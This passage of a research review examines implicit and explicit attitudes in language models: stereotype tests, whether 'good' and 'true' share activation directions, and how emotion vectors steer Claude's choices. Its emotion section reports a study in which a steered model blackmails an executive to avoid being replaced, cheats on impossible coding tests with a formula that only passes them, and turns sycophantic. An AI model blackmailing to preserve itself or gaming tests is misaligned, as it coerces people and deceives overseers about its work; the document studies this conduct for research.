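The explicit scale had a "neutral" option, which counted as no stereotype, but the implicit test had no such option. A model with no bias would score 0 on the explicit test by answering "neutral" but more than 0 on the implicit one. On the implicit test, it would complete the sentence stereotypically about 28% of the time if it picked two different names at random, and 50% of the time if it always picked one from each group. The average for race, 0.36, is therefore weak evidence of bias. The scores for gender are much harder to explain by chance, but they do not show how strong the associations are, because Zhao and colleagues set the models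 to give their most probable answer. A model that only slightly favoured the stereotype in every prompt would still score 1.

Their training experiment is more informative, because it changed one measure much more than the other. When they trained two small Llama models to prefer harmless replies, agreement with stereotypes fell to almost nothing, while implicit bias stayed within a fairly narrow range. This resembles Wilson and colleagues' idea that a new explicit attitude can form while an old implicit one remains. But the training might instead have taught the models to disagree with any sentence that makes a claim about a social group. That would be a rule about what to write, like the restaurant program's courtesy rule, and would not require a second attitude.

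### When the two tests concern different things

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found an even sharper contrast. They wrote closely matched direct and indirect prompts about racial stereotypes and gave them to two versions of Llama 3 70B, one only pretrained and one also post-trained.

| Measure | Pretrained only | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the stereotype when asked | 49.6% | 8.1% |
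| Paired "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training reduced explicit bias and increased implicit bias. This double dissociation rules out a single degree of prejudice that raises both measures.

But "black" and "white" are also colours. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model gave the stereotyped answer only 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. In a smaller Llama model, the activations for "black" and "white" in the indirect prompts resembled those for colours. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about race reduced the stereotyped answers from 97% to 71%. Much of the contrast therefore seems to arise because the direct questions were about race while the model treated the word task as being about colour, rather than because the model has two different attitudes to race.

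Ambiguity cannot explain every case, because the names "Julia" and "Ben" and the word "transgender" have no second meaning of this kind. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) gave the word task to seven models in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired "transgender" with negative words and "cisgender" with positive ones.

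### Does reasoning correct the bias?

People can sometimes correct an automatic reaction by thinking about it. Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning has a similar effect on models. They gave Bai and colleagues' task to four families of models, with and without written reasoning before the answer, and averaged the scores over 15 stereotypes.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
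|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the scores for GPT and Claude by more than two thirds but had no significant effect on Gemini or Llama. The drop is easier to attribute to reasoning for Claude, because it comes from turning reasoning on and off in the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT, the researchers had to compare two models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

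The next test used words that are neutral in themselves but tend to appear near positive or negative words. "Cause" often occurs near words like "damage", and "restore" near words like "peace". When asked directly, the models rated the two sets about equally, but they tended to pair words like "cause" with negative words and words like "restore" with positive ones. Reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any model family. The direct ratings covered only four words of each kind, so they could have missed a moderate difference, and the difference in Claude's ratings was fairly close to significant (p = 0.069).

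This pattern has a parallel in theories of human judgement. In *The MODE model*, Fazio and Olson argue that whether people act spontaneously or deliberately depends mainly on motivation and opportunity. Reasoning might give a model the opportunity to correct its associations, and training against stereotypes might provide something like the motivation. A model would have no comparable reason to stop associating "cause" with bad things. Differences in training could also explain why reasoning helped some model families and not others.

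However, Apsel and Jones did not analyse the reasoning, so they could not tell whether the models corrected an initially stereotyped answer. Reasoning might instead have helped the models interpret "black" as a race. Or the models might have identified the task as a bias test and split the words evenly, which gives a score of 0 without any change in their associations. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by interrupting the reasoning at several points and asking for the word pairings each time. If the pairings began stereotyped and became more balanced after the model identified a problem, that would look more like deliberate correction.

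### Straattaal in people and models

The Straattaal study compared direct and indirect measures in both people and models. Oldenhof and colleagues recruited 90 native Dutch speakers and analysed results from the 83 who reported no distractions. Participants took the IAT and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate Straattaal and Standard Dutch on six qualities, including whether they associated each with people from a migration background and how positively they evaluated it.

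Both measures showed a strong association with migrants, with an average *D* of 0.99 and an average gap of 45 points between the two ratings. But people's scores on the two measures were only weakly correlated (r = 0.19, p = 0.09). Even if each measure had a reliability as low as 0.5, correcting for this would raise the correlation only to 0.38.

Seven models did the same rating task and a version of the word-association test. They assigned 75 Straattaal words and their Standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names, such as Ayoub and Dennis. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

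| Model | Word-association score | Gap in migration ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −18 |

The implicit and explicit measures agreed much more closely in models than they do in people. Across the models and three perspectives (a Straattaal user, a non-user and no instruction), they correlated at 0.58. The correlation was higher when the word task named the language varieties and ethnic groups, as the rating task did. It is reported as 0.67 in one part of the paper and 0.73 in another. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that the two measures reflect partly different processes in people but draw on overlapping associations in models.

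That explanation is plausible, but the difference in correlations is weak evidence for it. Nearly all the people associated Straattaal with migrants, while the models ranged from almost no association to a very strong one, and correlations tend to be higher when the things being compared vary more. The models' Straattaal vocabulary also varied. In a pretest, the best model, GPT-5.1, defined 36% of 228 words correctly. A model that doesn't recognise a word has little basis for linking it to migrants, so differences in vocabulary could make the two measures agree.

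Oldenhof and colleagues also checked whether the word task measures implicit attitudes by giving a version of it to 40 other people. They assigned six Straattaal words and six Standard Dutch words to names, without time pressure. Their average bias score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 completed tests every word went to the stereotypical name. Telling people what the categories were made no difference. The researchers concluded that participants had probably noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately, so the task measured explicit attitudes indirectly.

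Their scores did not correlate significantly with their ratings of Straattaal either. If both tasks measured explicit attitudes, a weak correlation alone is not evidence of two processes. More likely, the correlation was weak because so many people had the maximum score, which left little variation in the scores.

On the word task, the models' answers varied more from word to word, and naming the categories raised their scores by 0.36. The models may therefore have relied less on a general rule for sorting the words, but that does not make their associations automatic.

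The study also shows that a belief and an evaluation can respond differently to the same instruction. Telling the models to answer as Straattaal users shifted their evaluations by 56 points in Straattaal's favour, but weakened the association with migrants by only 12 points. People showed a milder version of this pattern, as Straattaal users evaluated it about 21 points more favourably than non-users did, with no significant difference in the association. However, the IAT and the word task covered only the association with migrants, which is a belief about who speaks Straattaal. They did not test whether anyone's implicit liking of Straattaal differed from their stated opinion.

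### What would show two processes in a model?

An indirect measure does not ask for the attitude it is meant to reveal. An automatic process happens without intention or is hard to control. A host who judges a guest's opinion of dinner by how much they eat is measuring it indirectly, but a polite guest may finish the plate deliberately. Similarly, a model's word pairings can reveal an association without showing what kind of process produced it.

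Oldenhof and colleagues point out that a model uses the same parameters in both tasks, so different answers may only reflect different ways of eliciting the same associations. But shared parameters do not rule out two processes. Gawronski and Bodenhausen assume that people, too, store everything in a single network, and they distinguish the two processes by what each responds to. Associative learning should depend on how often things occur together, while propositional learning should depend on how they are related and whether the claim about them is true.

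Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on texts about an invented drug. They would vary how often the drug's name appears near unpleasant symptoms and, separately, whether the texts say that the drug relieves or causes them. If the frequency changed the model's word pairings but not its stated opinion of the drug, and the described effect changed its opinion but not its pairings, that would be a double dissociation between implicit and explicit attitudes to the same object. The pairing task should use words unrelated to illness, such as "sunset" and "garbage", since a model might pair the drug with "pain" only because the drug treats pain. Both tasks should offer the same options, including a neutral one.

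Researchers could then use steering to test whether the two effects have separate internal causes, by looking for one direction that changes the pairings but not the opinion and another that does the reverse. To find out whether the associative effect is automatic, they could tell the model to ignore how often the words had appeared together. If the pairings remained biased when the model answered immediately but became neutral when it could reason first, the effect would have one of the main features of an automatic process in people.

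## Do models represent "good" and "true" separately?

If a model's evaluation of something is separate from its beliefs about it, we would expect its activations to encode "good" and "true" along different directions. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that true and false statements separate along a line in activation space, and that editing the activations could make a model treat false statements as true. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found a direction that separates positive words from negative ones. These findings did not establish whether the two directions are the same.

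If a model's directions for "good" and "true" nearly coincide, steering it to represent a claim as better also makes it represent the claim as truer. Suppose that *v* is a direction for goodness and *w* is the direction a truth probe uses, both of length 1. Adding α*v* to the activations changes the probe's reading by α(*w · v*). The product *w · v* is the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. With α = 2, the truth reading would rise by 1.8 if the cosine were 0.9, but by only 0.2 if it were 0.1.

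### The case for one shared direction

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, make the strongest case that the directions for "good" and "true" are largely the same. They asked Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to judge 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The model answered "A" for support or "B" for oppose, or gave a rating from 0 to 9.

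They recorded the model's activations at the last token before the answer and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these varied most. For this step, they chose 134 statements that the model supported and opposed about equally often. In layer 28 of 48, the direction accounted for 26% of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's choices. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

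Lu and colleagues then found two more directions in the same way. For the valence direction, they had the model classify 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. For the truth direction, they had it judge whether statements about the order of letters in the alphabet were right or wrong. Readings along the original direction correlated at 0.964 with those along the valence direction and at 0.995 with those along the truth direction, so they called the original direction the valence-assent axis.

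Steering along this axis changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be, even when the answers were "M" and "N" instead of "A" and "B". It also changed the model's choice between "correct" and "incorrect" in a meaningless context, but not its choice between "apple" and "banana".

Steering also changed the model's reasoning. When steered towards the wrong answer, the model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by stating that "i" comes before "h". In a question about toads and frogs, it focused on their differences when steered towards "no" and cited their shared classification when steered towards "yes". On debatable claims, such as that aliens have visited Earth, both its arguments and its conclusions moved from opposition towards support.

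Lu and colleagues repeated the work on eight models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In all eight, steering changed value judgements and sentiment ratings, and steering away from the truth made the models produce more false reasoning consistent with their answers.

### Goodness, or the answer about to be given?

In all the tasks used to find these directions, the model was about to give a favourable or unfavourable answer, such as "support", "positive" or "right". The axis may encode that answer, in which case the model could still represent "good" and "true" separately.

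Lu and colleagues' own data give this explanation some support. They measured how well the axis predicted the models' answers about letter order and how well it predicted the correct answers. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

| Model | Answers correct | Predicting the model's answer | Predicting the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.887 |
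| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 0.938 | 0.999 |

Gemma's answers were no better than guesses, yet the axis predicted them perfectly. Seven of the eight models showed the same tendency. In the largest model, however, the axis tracked the truth better than the model's answers did, so in that model the axis cannot be only a signal of the coming answer.

Lu and colleagues partly accept this interpretation. They use "assent" to mean that the model endorses a claim, whether or not it is true, and they expect the axis to matter little for questions such as "3 + 8 = ?", which require no verdict. But the same doubt applies to valence. The model had to call each word "Positive" or "Negative", so its answer almost always matched the word's valence.

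*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly such a match can mislead. Gemma 2 9B was rewarded in a game for telling an ally a secret digit, 0 or 1, and telling a rival the other digit. A probe trained to read the true digit from conversations with allies ranked fewer than 1% of pairs correctly in conversations with rivals. With allies, the true digit is always the required answer, so training on those conversations alone doesn't determine which of the two the probe will detect. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation ranked every pair correctly.

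A better version of the objection is that the axis encodes a general yes or no rather than a particular word, and later layers turn this into whatever answer the prompt requires. Lu and colleagues used different letters in different tasks, and *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found that models steered along truth directions sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein".

The choice between word pairs is harder to explain this way, because the model had not been asked a question. However, "correct" and "incorrect" are themselves words for accepting and rejecting claims. A separate result for pairs such as "gain" and "loss" would be better evidence that the axis concerns goodness. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) argues that steering along emotional directions works by making some words more probable than others, and that this is enough to change behaviour such as refusals. Even a preference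 for "gain" over "loss" could arise in this way, without any change in what the model evaluates as good.

### Similar readings from different directions

The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 compare readings. When Lu and colleagues compared the directions themselves, the similarities were much lower.

| Compared with the valence-assent axis | Qwen2.5 14B | Range across eight models |
|---|---|---|
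| Readings along the valence direction | 0.964 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| The valence direction itself | 0.556 | 0.33 to 0.68 |
| Readings along the truth direction | 0.995 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| The truth direction itself | 0.640 | 0.38 to 0.80 |

These overlaps are still substantial, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. But the directions are far from identical. Assuming the similarity of 0.64 is a cosine, steering with α = 2 would change the truth reading by about 1.3, compared with 2 for identical directions.

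A small example shows how readings can agree so closely when directions do not. Suppose activations have three independent features, the first of which is the coming answer. Let *v* = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and *w* = (0.8, 0, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.64. The correlation between readings along *v* and *w* is

r = *v*ᵀΣ*w* / √(*v*ᵀΣ*v* × *w*ᵀΣ*w*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each feature varies. If the answer has a variance of 100 and the other features have a variance of 1, *r* is 64 / 64.36, or 0.99. If all three have the same variance, *r* is 0.64. Questions that differ mainly in their answers can therefore make two directions look almost identical.

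The lower figures do not prove that "good" and "true" are separate either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula to compare truth probes trained on different datasets. The formula explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Activations barely vary along most of their dimensions, so two probes can differ in those dimensions, which lowers their cosine, and still detect the same thing.

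Lu and colleagues compared the valence and truth directions with the axis, but not with each other. Given cosines of 0.556 and 0.640 with the axis, the cosine between the two directions can be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.99. Steering along the axis would change both readings anywhere in this range, because the axis overlaps with both directions. The steering results are therefore compatible with separate directions for "good" and "true".

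### An experiment that would decide

To separate the explanations, researchers could use statements in which truth and pleasantness vary independently.

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| True | Vaccination eradicated smallpox. | Smallpox killed millions of people. |
| False | Vaccination eradicated malaria. | Smallpox killed millions of people last year. |

They would also have to reverse the questions, so that "yes" is sometimes an unfavourable verdict, because models can favour one answer whichever way a question is worded. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on English questions, models leaned towards "no" both when asked if they agreed with a statement and when asked if they disagreed.

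For the true but unpleasant statement that smallpox killed millions of people, the explanations predict different readings just before the answer.

| Question | Truth alone | Goodness alone | Shared verdict | Coming answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this true? | High | Low | High | High |
| Is this false? | High | Low | High | Low |
| Is this good? | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Is this bad? | High | Low | Low | High |

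The "shared verdict" column is closest to Lu and colleagues' theory. It assumes that one direction represents how well the statement meets whichever standard the question applies, however the question is phrased.

Researchers could then test for a double dissociation by steering the model. They would find one if steering along the truth direction changed the model's judgements of truth but not of pleasantness, and steering along the goodness direction did the reverse. It would also help to read the activations when the model has been given the statement without a question.

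No study appears to have run this whole experiment. There are hints elsewhere that representations of "good" and "true" overlap. For example, a direction that predicts which tasks a model will choose also separates true statements from false ones. Two studies come closer to the full design.

### Moral verdicts and praise

Ying and colleagues tested truth probes on moral verdicts as well as facts. They gave replies to Llama 3.3 70B as input, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and, after the description of an action, "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, and a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

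This is evidence against "good" and "true" sharing a direction. "This is wrong", said of a cruel act, is true but unfavourable, so a probe that detected goodness should give it a low reading. As long as the data include correct and incorrect verdicts on both good and bad acts, the probe seems to detect whether the verdict is correct. The researchers also supplied the replies, so the probe was not just detecting an answer that the model was about to choose. But they did not look for a direction for goodness, so they could not compare the two.

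In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) varied whether a user's claim was correct, whether the model agreed with it and whether the reply praised the user. In one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and repeats the mistake. The researchers used only questions the model could answer correctly by itself. They averaged the activations for each type of reply and subtracted the average for all the others to get directions for praise, for agreement with true claims and for agreement with false ones.

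In Qwen3 30B, the praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions in every layer. Steering towards praise changed how often the model praised users by 9.3 percentage points on average and changed agreement by at most 0.4 points. Steering towards agreement with false claims changed how often the model agreed with them by 16.6 points and changed the other behaviours by at most 1.0 point. Praise and agreement could have risen together in these tests, so the results are good evidence that the two are separable. The separation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering towards praise changed praise by 38.8 points and agreement by up to 7.9 points.

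*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) supports treating praise as an evaluation. It defines agreement as adopting a user's position, and praise as how positively the model evaluates the position, the contribution or the user. But in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiment, the praise was for the user and the agreement was with a claim about arithmetic. A person can likewise think a friend is brilliant but has made a mistake. The experiment shows that liking a person and accepting their claim can be separate in a model, but leaves open whether the model separates how good something is from what is true of it.

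The two agreement directions are more informative about truth. They were almost identical in early layers (cosine about 0.99) but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (about 0.07). The model gives the same kind of reply in both cases, so the later layers must encode something besides agreement.

Vennemeyer and colleagues' result could arise even if the model has only one kind of agreement. Suppose it has one direction for agreement and another, at right angles and equally strong, for whether its answer is correct. Give each feature a value of 1 or −1, and suppose all four combinations are equally common. Agreement with a false claim is then (1, −1), and the other three combinations average (−1/3, 1/3). Subtracting that average gives (4/3, −4/3). The same calculation for agreement with a true claim gives (4/3, 4/3), which is at right angles to the first direction. The result is therefore what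 one would expect if agreement and correctness each had its own direction, which counts against a single axis for both.

Their steering results are weaker evidence on this point. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. A general push towards agreement would therefore have looked selective, because only agreement with false claims could rise. A general push towards disagreement would also have looked selective, because agreement with false claims could hardly fall. On a harder set of questions, where the model already agreed with many false claims, the effects were still selective but less so.

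### There may be no single direction for truth

Asking whether "good" and "true" share a direction assumes that each has one. Research on truth directions has made this doubtful.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues found directions that identified every kind of truth and others that identified only one. When they erased the information that identified one kind, probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering with the general direction slightly reduced it.

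Ying and colleagues found that their probes also failed on sycophancy. They asked a model science questions, then asked again after a user with expert credentials had suggested an answer. Probes trained on ordinary statements did poorly at distinguishing replies in which the model switched to the user's answer from replies in which it kept its own. They scored 0.74 on the pretrained version of Llama 70B and 0.62 on the post-trained version, where 0.5 is guessing. Ying and colleagues describe the switched answers as lies. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may sometimes have come to believe the user's answer, in which case a truth probe should not detect a lie.

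Truth directions also depend on the wording of the prompt. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, these probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, treating "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A probe that detects whether a city and a country go together would make the same mistake. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, but probes there still did badly on statements that required counting through a list of five cities.

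The instructions in the prompt also made a large difference. For simple facts, the direction Poulis and colleagues found when the model just read a statement was almost at right angles to the one they found when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. Different ways of asking for a verdict gave similar directions. Lu and colleagues found their directions using only prompts that asked for a verdict, so part of the overlap between "good" and "true" may come from asking the model to judge.

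A rough comparison supports this. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) derived directions for correctness from three tests of knowledge and reasoning in five models, and no two had a cosine above 0.31. Lu and colleagues' axis for support, derived from opinions about social issues, had a similarity of 0.64 with their direction for truth. Two directions for truth can evidently differ more than a direction for truth and one for support, although the two studies used different models and methods, and ordinary cosines are an imperfect guide.

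Models may represent truth and falsehood along two different directions, rather than as opposite ends of one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, gave 16 models true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They trained one probe to pick out true statements from the rest and another to pick out false ones. The two probes' directions had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they span, of 1.93 out of a possible 2, whereas exact opposites would have a rank of 1.

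The usual formula for effective rank would also give 1.93 if the three kinds of statement formed the corners of an equilateral triangle. The figure therefore shows mainly that statements about invented things lie off the line between true and false, perhaps only because their names are unfamiliar. It is still a problem for a single axis of assent, on which a claim about an invented thing would have to fall somewhere between acceptance and rejection.

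Models may also represent positive and negative valence separately. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, compared sentences such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" with versions in which the person was rejected or had only received an email. He copied activations from the emotional sentences into the neutral ones, one layer at a time, to see where they most affected the next word. In three small models, the effect of good news peaked 53% to 66% of the way through the layers, and the effect of bad news at 14% to 27%. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" are easy to recognise early, while good news takes more context to interpret. If so, the early peak may reflect vocabulary more than evaluation. Testing bad news that contains no obviously negative words would show whether the peak remains.

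## Do emotion-like states inside a model change its choices and conduct?

A direction in a model's activations can represent an emotion without affecting anything the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tested for effects by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with their emotion vectors and observing which activities it preferred. They also gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, cheat at programming and go along with a user's delusions.

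The researchers derived the 171 emotion vectors from stories Claude wrote. The prompts banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey desperation, for example, through a character's circumstances, thoughts and actions. The researchers used only the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They also removed the main patterns found in activations on unemotional dialogues, so that the vectors would depend less on things unrelated to emotion.

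### From emotions to preferences

To measure preferences, the researchers wrote 64 activities, from helping with poetry to planning a terrorist attack. Claude chose between every pair in both orders, and the researchers converted these 4,032 comparisons into Elo ratings. Separately, they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the activation of emotion vectors on the words that named it. The table shows some of the results.

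| Activity | Elo rating | "Blissful" reading | "Hostile" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit when you are uncertain or wrong | 2885 | 0.004 | −0.008 |
| Be trusted with something important | 2465 | 0.009 | −0.001 |
| Write and debug Python code all day | 1589 | 0.023 | −0.014 |
| Work on something you find boring | 1159 | 0.023 | −0.024 |
| Help defraud elderly people | 583 | −0.009 | 0.022 |

Across all 64 activities, the ratings correlated at 0.71 with the "blissful" readings and −0.74 with the "hostile" ones. Part of this relationship comes from 16 unsafe or misaligned activities, such as fraud or escaping human oversight. Without them, the correlations calculated from the published figures are about 0.49 and −0.51. Even so, boring work had a low rating despite one of the higher "blissful" readings, and admitting uncertainty had the highest rating despite a low "blissful" reading.

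The researchers then tested 35 emotion vectors by steering half of the activities and leaving the rest unsteered. They added each vector to the tokens that named the steered activities at a strength of 0.5, meaning the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

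On the standard Elo scale, an option rated *D* points above another should be chosen with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)). If Claude were indifferent between two activities, a 212-point gain for one would raise the chance of Claude choosing it from 50% to 77%, and a 303-point loss would lower that chance to 15%. These are large effects, but being trusted with something important was initially rated 1,882 points above fraud, so a typical shift would not reverse that preference.

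The better an emotion's readings predicted Claude's preferences, the more steering with that emotion changed those preferences (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that steering did more than confuse the model, since confusion alone would not raise its ratings when steered with positive emotions and lower them when steered with negative ones.

### Did Claude still understand the options?

Steering could change Claude's preference for an activity by changing how Claude evaluates it or by changing what Claude takes it to be. In the second case, Claude would be like someone who drinks bleach from a lemonade bottle because they mistake it for lemonade, not because they have come to like bleach.

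Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to describe what it is like to help defraud elderly people, while applying emotion vectors to the words that named the activity. With the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.1, Claude refused, as it normally would. At 0.3, it still mentioned fraud but called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about spreading happiness and did not mention fraud. With the "hostile" vector at 0.5, Claude responded to a request to describe explaining science with a string of insults and nothing about science.

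The preference experiment also used a strength of 0.5, so the ratings may have changed partly because Claude lost track of what the activities were. Even at 0.3, it wrote about bringing joy to elderly people, which reflects a false belief about what fraud does to them. The steering therefore changed beliefs as well as feelings, and it is unclear how much the feelings contributed. A cleaner test would include factual questions about each steered activity, such as whether anyone would lose money, to see whether preferences still shift at strengths where Claude answers correctly.

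### Blackmail and cheating

Weaker steering was enough to change Claude's conduct. In one test, Claude played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues note that the test used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final version did not blackmail anyone because it recognised the test too often.

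Another test consisted of programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. In one, Claude had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an unrealistic time limit. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so Claude could pass by using a formula that works for such lists but gives wrong answers for some others. The table shows how often Claude used blackmail in the scenario with Alex and how often it cheated in the summing task. All steering was at a strength of 0.05.

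| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

Valence, or how good or bad a feeling is, does not explain these effects alone, because steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering towards anger increased it at low strengths, but at higher strengths Claude told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

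Claude's stated beliefs sometimes changed along with its conduct. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and Claude then argued that blackmail was ethically justified. Without steering, it usually expressed some concern about the ethics even when it chose blackmail. The lack of nervousness may have changed its conduct directly or by changing its moral judgement.

The vectors may also represent more than feelings, because they capture whatever distinguishes each emotion's stories, including what the characters do. In one "desperate" story, a man waits outside a woman's office although his lawyer has warned that he will be arrested if he contacts her again. In another, a scientist about to lose his project sends copies of his work to his personal email. If desperate characters often break rules, the "desperate" vector may partly represent rule-breaking, and steering with it could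 cause cheating directly, rather than through a feeling. Researchers could test this by building the vector from stories in which desperate people follow the rules and checking whether it still increases cheating.

### Conduct without visible emotion

When the researchers steered Claude away from "calm" in the summing task, it cheated and its reasoning was agitated, with words in capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they steered it towards "desperate", it cheated just as often, but the transcript they present is methodical and shows no clear sign of emotion.

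This result separates the feeling Claude expresses from the emotion its activations represent. Someone who read only the text would have concluded that Claude's cheating had no emotional cause. But the evidence is a small number of transcripts, and the researchers do not report how often steered replies contained emotional language. The result also does not show that affect and behaviour are separable, because the internal state and the conduct changed together.

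In tests of sycophancy, steering changed the positions Claude took as well as its tone. One user believed their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally replied that people remember coincidences and forget the misses. When steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a gift, and when steered away, it rejected the belief more bluntly. In general, steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

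By contrast, steering towards praise hardly affected agreement in the experiment by Vennemeyer and colleagues. The "loving" vector seems to represent more than praise, perhaps because loving characters in stories tend to accept what other people tell them. It is also unclear whether Claude's beliefs changed. Claude might still have represented the user's claim as false without saying so, and a truth probe could help to test this.

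### Momentary emotions and lasting attitudes

Emotion vectors track only the emotion that matters at each point in the text, whereas a person who receives terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Just before Claude replied, the vectors mostly reflected the tone of the coming reply. Readings at that point correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

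Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting mood in Claude. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character felt one of 15 emotions but sometimes hid it or talked about something else. In new dialogues of the same kind, it identified hidden emotions 76% of the time, versus about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they doubted that it had found a persistent emotional state. Claude can refer back to earlier text, so it may keep a consistent tone without storing a mood.

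Claude also uses the same emotion vectors for whoever is speaking, whether that is the user, the Assistant or a character in a story. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, Williams (2026) argues that this makes the vectors unlike human pleasures and pains, which people feel as their own.

For the study of attitudes, it matters whether an emotion is about the thing the model is evaluating. In the preference experiment, the researchers attached an emotion to the words for an activity, which resembles the affective component of an attitude. In the blackmail and programming tests, they changed Claude's emotional state throughout the task, which is closer to the experiment where a good mood made people like a new pen. These tests show that a passing state can change conduct, but they do not show how Claude feels about blackmail.

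### Would the model act differently without the emotion?

Even when steering along a direction changes a model's behaviour, its ordinary behaviour may not depend on that direction. Other mechanisms may produce most of the ordinary behaviour, in which case removing the direction would hardly change it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, compared adding a "valence" direction to a model's activations with removing it. A small model, Qwen3 4B, moved through a maze described in text. Partway through, an unavoidable wind carried it to a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. In half the runs, a message gave the destination three steps in advance. The researchers calculated the direction by subtracting the average activations after bad outcomes from the average after good ones.

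A bad announcement changed about 41% of the model's actions before the wind arrived and shifted its activations by about 3.4 units along the valence direction. Adding the same shift without an announcement changed only 3.8% of actions, while shifts of the same size in random directions changed at most 1%. The valence direction therefore affected behaviour, but its effect was about a tenth as large as the announcement's.

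To remove the direction, the researchers replaced the activations *h* with *h* − (*v · h*)*v*, where *v* has length 1, which sets the reading along *v* to zero. This reduced the difference between the model's actions after good and bad announcements only from 0.313 to 0.303, where 0 means no difference. If the announcements worked mainly through this direction, the difference should have nearly disappeared. The result probably understates the direction's importance somewhat, because they removed it only at the token where the model chose its move, and the model could still have recovered the information from earlier tokens.

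Reinforcement learning on mazes, which rewarded the model for good results, made it rely more on the direction. Removing outcome directions at three layers reduced the difference between good and bad announcements by 19% after this training, compared with 2% before. A model's reliance on a direction can therefore change with training, and a result from one version may not apply to the next.

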